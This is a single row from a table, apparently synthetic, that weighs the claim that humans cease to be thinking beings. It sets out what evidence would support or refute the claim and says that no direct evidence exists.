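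| Humans cease to be thinking beings | Children in many communities who can't learn to judge even with good teaching | Children who learn to judge although their parents had stopped | No direct evidence; children of families who had never read learned to read at school; the claim also depends on what "thinking being" means |
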